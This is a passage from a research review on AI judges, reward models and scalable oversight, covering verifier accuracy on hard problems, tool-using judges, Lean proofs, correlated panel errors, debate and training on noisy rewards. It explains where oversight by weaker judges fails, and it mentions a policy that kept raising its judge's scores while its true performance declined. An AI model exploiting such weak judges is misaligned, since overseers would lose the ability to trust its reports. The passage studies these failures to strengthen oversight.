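| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-MATH-Shepherd | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions that the model accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first wrong step, so chance is not 50%. A model that accepts everything scores 0. A model that accepts 90% of correct solutions and finds the first wrong step in 13% of faulty ones scores about 23, close to Skywork's result on OlympiadBench.

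All four models did much worse on olympiad problems than on school problems. Some of the drop may come from longer solutions, which offer more steps to choose from. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the drop to the training data, since most process reward models are trained on GSM8K and MATH and lack an understanding of harder questions. But some skill carries over, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH beat Skywork's model of the same size on both olympiad sets.

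Training on more labels does not necessarily make a reward model work on hard problems. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a standard process reward model on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, which includes problems from every MATH level. It still struggled to choose among solutions to problems from levels 3 to 5 and to the harder physics questions in GPQA. A reasoning version built from the same base model did better on these problems after training on about 8,000 labels. For its training data, they had another model write checks of solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts on every step matched the human labels.

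The reasoning version was trained only on mathematics, yet it beat the standard one by 8% on physics and 4.5% on code. Its base model could already reason about hard problems, so the labels probably taught it to apply that ability to checking. This form of the proposal is more promising because the labels don't have to teach everything that a correct hard solution requires. However, which problems the reward model can judge then depends on what its base model can already do.

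Prompted judges, which are not trained on easy labels, also have limited use on hard problems. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o or a 7-billion-parameter model to filter out wrong solutions, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose by at most 10 points.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied the effect of the difficulty gap more closely, though with solvers. They estimated difficulty from the leaderboard results of thousands of language models. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the probability of a correct answer is

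1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

One study split each of six datasets into ten bins by estimated difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

Human measures of difficulty predicted these estimates poorly. On MATH, for example, the number of steps in a solution correlated at −0.08 with difficulty for models. Problems that people find easy to check may therefore include some that are hard for models, which could help the proposal but also makes the gap hard to measure. Results also vary by task and method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small graph problems improved results on larger ones with every method except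 plain fine-tuning.

### Why the same reward model can help on MATH and fail on JudgeBench

The MATH experiments measured how many problems a system solved after a reward model had helped to train it or choose its answers. JudgeBench measures how often a judge or reward model picks the better answer in a single close pair. A weak reward model can do badly on these pairs and still help a system solve many problems, because voting over many solutions averages out the reward model's random errors.

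Suppose a policy writes 200 solutions to a problem. Sixty reach the correct answer, 70 share one wrong answer, and the rest reach various other answers. A majority vote picks the wrong answer. Suppose a verifier then filters the solutions, accepting 60% of correct ones and 40% of incorrect ones, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of only 60%. On average it keeps 36 correct solutions and 28 with the common wrong answer. If its mistakes on different solutions are independent, the correct answer will win the vote about nine times in ten. But if the verifier always misses the mistake behind the common wrong answer, it will keep all 70 of those solutions, and that answer will still win.

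Selection is also easier when the candidates differ greatly in quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows that if quality and scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, choosing the top-scored candidate gives half the improvement that a perfect selector would. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, the share was 50.2%. Under the same assumptions, the selector would order two candidates correctly 89% of the time if their quality differed by three standard deviations, but only 52% of the time if it differed by a tenth of one. A useful selector can therefore be near chance on close pairs, though the calculation assumes that quality varies by degree, which correctness does not.

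Voting also works only if the policy can already solve the problem fairly often. If only two of the 200 solutions were correct, the verifier above would keep about one of them, along with 28 copies of the common wrong answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found a similar dependence in reinforcement learning with a learned judge. On hard problems the judge was overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. A policy trained with a hybrid version of the reward still solved 52.1% of level 5 MATH problems, 7.3 points more than before training. Training with an answer key instead added 5.8 points, which is not significantly different. The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it did not learn to solve new ones.

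The wrong answers in the MATH experiments were probably also easier to detect, because Llemma was a much weaker solver than GPT-4o, which wrote the main JudgeBench pairs. The best results on MATH therefore combine a small difficulty gap, many samples and a weak policy. Supervising a strong model on problems beyond human ability would involve a gap of unknown size and subtler errors.

Developers who have labels only for easy problems would also struggle to tell whether their reward model still works on hard ones. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), most process reward models performed about equally well on GSM8K, but one was far ahead of the others on OlympiadBench, and it could not have been identified from the GSM8K results.

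## Can tools, panels, debate or a few expert labels repair the judgments?

Each of these remedies can help only when it supplies what the judge lacks. Running code helps with anything a program can compute, and a proof checker is nearly decisive when someone can state the problem formally. Panels help less than their size suggests, because strong models often make the same mistakes. Debate helps some weak judges and makes others worse. A few expert labels can correct a judge's average score but not its individual verdicts.

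### Judges that run code

An ordinary AI judge works only from the answers and context in its prompt, a setup that *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls passive. A judge with tools can gather its own evidence, for instance by writing a short program and reading the output.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wanted a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, judging without tools, counted 23 Os in the first answer and 20 in the second, then chose the second because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge, built from the same model, ran a short Python program that counted 58 and 60 Os and found lower-case text in the second answer, so it chose the first.

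The team trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples with known preferences. A correct verdict received a reward of 1 if the code ran without errors, the judge ran it at most three times, and the output followed the required format. Other correct verdicts received 0.1, and wrong ones received 0. The table gives pairwise accuracy. Chance is 50% on every test except JudgeBench, where it depends on the scoring rule.

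| Test | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B with code, no extra training | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| MATH | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| CodeJudgeBench, code generation | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| GPQA | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

TIR-Judge improved most on precise instructions, which a program can often check exactly. It barely improved on GPQA, probably because Python can't supply a missing fact about chemistry, though a search engine might. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Findeis and others that gave judges both code execution and web search. The gains depended on the task.

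Access to code did little to help the untrained model and lowered its score on CodeJudgeBench by six points. Syntax errors probably weren't the cause, since they affected only about 5% of its code. A more likely cause is that a judge with access to code still has to find an input that makes the program fail.

Only part of TIR-Judge's gain came from the tool. A text-only version trained on the same data did worse on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety. All these Qwen3 judges had long reasoning switched off. With it switched on, and without running code, Qwen3-8B scored 71.2% on code generation in Jiang and colleagues' test, about the same as TIR-Judge. At this size, running code may partly replace long reasoning instead of adding to it.

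### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean can replace the judge when the proof is formal. It tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails, however persuasive the argument sounds.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and that Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

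Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had read and understood it. An attempted proof he discussed in 2019 had turned out to be fallacious, the kind of failure Lean is designed to catch.

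People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the intended one. The conjecture is about polynomials of degree *d* in any number of 0-or-1 variables, whose values stay between 0 and 1 but vary appreciably. In any such polynomial, at least one variable should have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*, no matter how many variables there are. If the formal version had let that bound shrink as the number of variables grew, Lean would have certified an easy theorem that doesn't settle anything about quantum computers.

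Lean also can't check claims about what a theorem means. This one rules out exponential savings only for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. Yet Aaronson complains that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the "dream of quantum supremacy" was dead. People also still have to work to understand the proof, and four researchers who had proved a special case wrote an exposition of it.

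Translating mathematics into Lean used to be a large project. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the mathematician Johan Commelin had expected to need a year or more to verify one proof by Peter Scholze. AI has made the translation much faster. But many judgments, such as whether a research idea is promising or whether an agent did what its user wanted, have no formal version.

### Panels and repeated votes

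Where no checker exists, developers can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges err independently, but shared errors don't average out. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same pairs. As a panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.44, a thousand judges are worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

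Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | ρ | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
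| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The majority verdict of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Three judges with 92% accuracy would reach 98% if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of the three Gemini models.

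The effective number doesn't measure how accurate a panel's verdicts are. A judge that answered at random would make uncorrelated errors, so it could raise the effective number without improving the verdicts. Adding five weak models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate.

RewardBench 2 is fairly easy for frontier models. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related preferences, the six frontier judges averaged 68% accuracy. Taking their majority verdict didn't help (67.3%), although the mixed panel of 11 reached 71.3%.

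Ignoring shared errors can also make evaluations look too certain. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, an analyst might mistakenly treat the votes as 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting votes this way produced a statistically significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on half of the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average accuracy of 50%. A majority vote over 101 of its verdicts would be right on about 98% of the first half and 2% of the second, so the average would still be 50%. Repetition reduces randomness, but it also makes the judge wrong more often on the pairs it usually gets wrong.

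Reasoning seems to make such repeated errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two sizes of Qwen3 answer questions from five benchmarks eight times each, with reasoning switched on and off. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same:

Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

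where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is how many of them gave answer *a*. If four of six wrong answers agree and the other two are each different, the probability is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. On MATH problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that grades by solving the problem itself could reach the same wrong solution several times and so repeat the same wrong verdict. The damage to voting was small in Althoubi's experiment because reasoning also cut the share of problems on which the model was usually wrong by a factor of 2.7. Giving confident answers more weight did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model.

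### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, chooses between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

Debate can help a judge that lacks information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after human consultancy. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a clear difference.

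*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which the judge was 77% accurate with debate and 68% with one consultant. When the judge read separate speeches for both answers, with no chance for either side to reply, accuracy was 75%, so most of the benefit came from hearing both cases rather than the rebuttals.

On hard mathematics or code, the judge can usually read everything it needs but lacks the skill to assess it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) treats this lack of skill and a lack of information as separate settings. A debater can quote a decisive sentence from a story the judge can't see, but has no hidden text to quote when the judge already has the whole proof. Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic in 2024 and found that debate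 improved on consultancy by less than it did in the hidden-text experiments.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate makes up for a judge's lack of skill. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model critiqued it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Gains are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

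| Task | Strong model (share solved) | Judge (share solved) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

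(The gain in the first row was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.)

A bigger gap in solving ability did not guarantee a bigger gain, as the three coding rows show. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In those cases, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without testing it.

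Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. The experiment covered only five pairings, so the proposed conditions are still a hypothesis. The critic was also free to give its own assessment, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a critic tries to mislead the judge.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains in theoretical terms why debate still depends on the judge. In the paper's model, a judge with no ability to solve the task picks at random between opposing answers, and debate always leaves it with two of them. The paper proposes letting the advisers try to resolve their disagreement first. Accuracy then depends mainly on the advisers, but a judge that follows their agreement has no protection from mistakes they share.

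People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy after consultancy was about 50%.

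The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% for the final accuracy. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, at 65.3%.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models answered most questions correctly without debate, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they use debate on questions that are hard for them. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold false beliefs, but a model following such an instruction may respond to evidence differently than if it were actually mistaken.

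When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in groups of three, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (26%) than incorrect ones (18%). In groups of different models, minority judges gave up incorrect answers more often. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed groups of seven from 58% to 64%, but did not improve the accuracy of a larger group of identical judges.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

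Expert labels can correct a judge's evaluation of a model even if the judge itself stays the same. Experts label a small random sample of the model's answers, the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one, and the corrected estimate is

judge's average on the large sample + (experts' average − judge's average on the labelled sample).

Suppose a judge accepts 72% of 10,000 answers. On 200 labelled answers, it accepts 75% and experts accept 70%, so the corrected score is 72% minus 5 percentage points, or 67%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge adds little information to the 200 labels.

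Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels a judge can save. With unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected estimate is at best as precise as one from

1/(1 − *r*²)

times as many expert labels, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. The link to Youden's index is

*r*² = *J*² × *b*(1 − *b*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)),

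where *b* is the share of answers that are correct and *m* is the share the judge accepts. If both shares are one half, a judge with a *J* of 0.1 reduces 1,000 expert labels to 990, and one with a *J* of 0.5 reduces them to 750. At a *J* of 0 the judge saves nothing.

Their main theorem covers a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. *r*² is then at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives. The reduction can be much smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 94.4% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, but they only reduce the number of expert labels needed from 1,000 to about 800.

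In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A larger reduction is possible when judging is easier than solving. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the maximum reduction rises from half to three quarters.

Without correction, a judge can rank better models in reverse order. For example, several models might answer yes-or-no questions, each getting right every question the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

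Newer methods produce more accurate estimates from the same labels by accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's true and false positive rates together with the model's score, and uses the expert labels to rule out implausible rates. When answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, the method's average squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. This is compatible with Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers only unbiased estimates.

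*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels instead of using expert labels, but the method requires their errors to be independent after accounting for known features of the input and the labelling process. That assumption may not hold, because Hossain and colleagues found that the frontier models' errors stayed correlated after adjusting for the pairs' difficulty.

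These corrections can improve a benchmark score, but none of them identifies which verdicts are wrong, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to reward a particular answer.

### How reliable are the human labels?

All these corrections treat the expert labels as accurate. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that two such methods did better on average than using a small set of expert labels alone, but warned that expert labels can be noisy too.

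GPQA shows how much expertise matters. When Rein and colleagues introduced it in 2023, experts in the relevant field answered 65% of its questions correctly. Guessing would score 25%, and skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

These experts and non-experts solved questions rather than comparing answers, so their pairwise accuracy has to be estimated. If they graded only by solving, and their mistakes fell evenly on the wrong options, the experts would have a *J* of 0.53 and a pairwise accuracy of about 77%, and the non-experts would have a *J* of 0.12 and a pairwise accuracy of about 56%. The judges and reward models in Frick and colleagues' test scored between 53% and 63% on GPQA pairs, so on this rough estimate they were closer to capable non-experts than to experts.

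Expert labels are also slow to produce. Hard2Verify's took about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, labelling 1,000 solutions would take 2,500 hours, and a judge that halved the number of labels needed would still leave 1,250 hours of expert work. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, notes that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It also gets harder to add newer models to the comparison once the original experts are no longer available.

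## How much can reinforcement learning learn from a reward close to chance?

If a verifier's errors are random, a policy can learn from a reward that is only slightly better than chance, but it learns slowly, and slowest on the prompts it rarely solves. A reward slightly worse than chance can destroy the policy's existing abilities. Most of the experiments behind these findings add random errors to a reliable reward, but an AI judge's errors are seldom that random.

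### From pairwise accuracy to Youden's index

For a yes-or-no verifier, *J* equals the share of pairs in which it accepts only the correct answer minus the share in which it accepts only the incorrect one. If a coin toss settles the remaining pairs, it adds equally to both shares. The difference stays at *J* and the shares now add up to 1, which is where the earlier formula comes from:

pairwise accuracy = (1 + *J*)/2.

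A pairwise accuracy of 55% therefore means a *J* of 0.1. The 2024 reward models scored 48% to 61% on RM-Bench's same-style coding pairs, which corresponds to a *J* between −0.04 and 0.22.

The conversion is approximate for reward models, but their training signal is similar in size to a yes-or-no verifier's. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, a reward model with 55% accuracy scores correct answers 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. For a yes-or-no verifier with a *J* of 0.1 that accepts about half of all answers, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations.

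Average accuracy can hide large differences between prompts. A verifier with 55% accuracy might have a *J* of 0.1 on every prompt, or a *J* of 1 on 55% of prompts and −1 on the other 45%. In the second case, training would push the policy towards wrong answers on that 45%.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Much of today's reinforcement learning on mathematics and code uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant. It works like the training of reasoning judges described earlier, but with the policy's answers instead of the judge's critiques. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

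Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. A perfect verifier gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. A verifier that rejects the correct answer and accepts three wrong ones gives those three +1.29 each and the other five, including the correct answer, −0.77 each, so this update makes the policy worse. Whether the policy learns depends on the net effect of accurate and mistaken rewards over many groups.

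If the verifier accepts a share *q* of all answers, the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). In a large group, a correct answer has an average advantage of (true positive rate − *q*)/σ, and an incorrect one has (false positive rate − *q*)/σ. The difference is *J*/σ, where *J* is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. General leniency, measured by *q*, cancels out of the numerator, so only *J* gives the update a direction.

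### What the sign and size of *J* determine

Rad and colleagues used this difference to work out how the policy's success rate on a prompt, *s*, changes during training:

change in *s* per step = η × (*J*/σ) × *s*²(1 − *s*)²,

where η is the learning rate. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) appears twice for separate reasons. A group needs both correct and incorrect answers before there is anything to compare, and a probability near 0 or 1 moves very little when the model's internal scores change.

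The sign of *J* determines whether the success rate rises or falls, because only *J* can be negative. When *J* is above 0, correct answers become more common until they replace incorrect ones, and when it is below 0, they become rarer until they disappear. When *J* is 0, the success rate drifts at random. The equation describes average behaviour with small update steps and assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

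The policy learns faster when *J* is larger. Suppose it solves a prompt 5% of the time, and the verifier makes both kinds of error at the same rate. With a *J* of 0.8, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. That is 14% of all answers, so σ is 0.35 and *J*/σ is 2.31. With a *J* of 0.1, it accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of incorrect ones, so σ is 0.50 and *J*/σ is 0.20. The policy learns about 11 times more slowly from the second verifier.

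A low success rate slows learning even more. The table gives the learning speeds that the equation predicts, scaled so that the speed is 100 for a perfect verifier on a prompt the model solves half the time.

| Policy's success rate | Perfect verifier | *J* = 0.8 | *J* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 4.2 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.016 |

Judges are most likely to be near chance on hard prompts, so the two effects compound. Learning is about 5,000 times slower with a 1% success rate and a *J* of 0.1 than with a 50% success rate and a *J* of 0.8. In practice, a policy would improve on such a hard prompt mainly through what it learned from easier ones, an effect the equation leaves out.

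Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate", because training eventually reaches the same result with any verifier whose *J* is positive. They estimate that halving *J* roughly doubles the number of training steps. This estimate is exact when the model solves a prompt half the time and both kinds of error are equally common. On a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, reducing *J* from 1 to 0.5 makes learning about four times slower, because the errors also increase σ.

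"Rate, not fate" has two important exceptions. The first is when the policy never produces a correct answer. No verifier can then reward one, so the success rate stays at zero. The second is when the training objective includes a KL penalty, a common addition that pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and with a weaker reward this happens after less improvement. When the penalty is strong, the total improvement is roughly proportional to *J*/σ. In the 5% example, the policy trained with a *J* of 0.1 would stop after about an eleventh of the improvement, however long training ran.

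### When most rewarded answers are wrong

On hard prompts, most of the answers that even a fairly good verifier rewards are wrong. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones has a *J* of 0.6 and a pairwise accuracy of 80%. If 1% of a policy's answers are correct, only about 4% of the answers this verifier accepts are correct.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show this because every test pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. In training, the share of correct answers depends on the policy and can be much lower than half.

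The policy can still learn from these rewards. Only 1% of its answers are correct, but 4% of the answers the verifier accepts are. If a developer trained the policy to imitate accepted answers, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 80/20, or 4. The success rate would rise from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39% and then 72%. For a verifier with a *J* of 0.1 that accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of incorrect ones, the multiplier is only 1.22, and reaching 50% would take 23 rounds.

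This calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. If it always accepted one particular wrong answer, that answer would become more common relative to the correct ones in every round, because the verifier accepts correct answers only 80% of the time.

Small groups also add noise to training. When the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. A perfect verifier gives every answer in such a group the same reward, so the group doesn't change the policy. A verifier with a *J* of 0.1 accepts some answers in nearly every group, so training still makes some wrong answers more likely at the expense of others. If the errors are random, these updates have no consistent direction, but larger groups or more steps are needed to average them out.

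### Testing the prediction on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. They ran the tests on each answer, then changed some of the results at random to produce the true and false positive rates they had chosen. Training went through the problems twice, in 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

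| *J* | Pairwise accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 45% | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of *J*. In the last row, training with a verifier that had 45% pairwise accuracy destroyed almost all of the model's ability to solve these problems. The equation alone doesn't explain why this loss was so much faster than the learning at a *J* of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, pushing *J* down further.

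In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, the model learned more from the verifier that rejected many correct answers than from the one that accepted many incorrect ones, so *J* alone does not determine how much a model learns. The equation predicts this difference for hard prompts. At a success rate of 12.8%, *J*/σ is 1.56 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one, because accepting so many wrong answers adds variation to the rewards. On prompts that the policy usually solves, the order reverses, and strictness harms learning more than leniency does.

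The experiment gives less support to the claim that noise never changes the final result. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where longer runs would end. The published results include no runs with a positive *J* below 0.3, so the 55% pairwise accuracy prediction is extrapolated from the equation.

### How much random noise can training tolerate?

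In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 answers per problem, and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of unit tests an answer passed, or −0.25 if it contained no properly marked code block.

In their main experiment, they flipped all the test results in some groups, so that failed tests counted as passed and vice versa. Flipping 20% of the groups reverses 20% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 80%. The table gives the average reward near the end of training, measured with the true test results. The average reward before training was 0.487.

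| Groups flipped | Equivalent *J* | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

When the reward was wrong on 40% of comparisons, the policy still made about 80% of the improvement it made with clean rewards. When the reward was wrong on 20%, the policy scored 0.6 points lower than with clean rewards on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher.

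Some of this improvement may be unrelated to correctness. The team never altered the penalty for missing code, so the policy could always learn to finish its answer and present the code properly. Early answers often ran out of space before doing so. Even with half the groups flipped, the four runs reached an average peak of 0.599, well above the starting score. By the end of training, their average had fallen below the starting score.

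Flipping whole groups is also mild noise. It either preserves every comparison in the group or reverses them all, so for answers without a format penalty the expected update is the noise-free update multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of groups flipped. Errors on individual answers scramble the order within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of whole groups, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891. Flipping the results of 10% of answers individually lowered it to 0.864, and flipping individual test results lowered it to 0.854. A real judge's mistakes within a group are probably more like errors on individual answers.

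The policy also saw each problem about 33 times, with new errors drawn each time, so the errors could average out. An AI judge's errors are less likely to average out, because a judge that misreads a problem will often misread it again.

Two runs that used AI judges instead of the unit tests had very different results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge's scores for it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but a smaller share of the answers the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted were correct. One run per judge isn't enough to establish which property of the judges made the difference.

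Noise tolerance varies between models and training methods. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. In another study they cite, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning doesn't cover that study's conditions, which were a fixed training budget, a KL penalty and no clipping (a limit on the size of updates).

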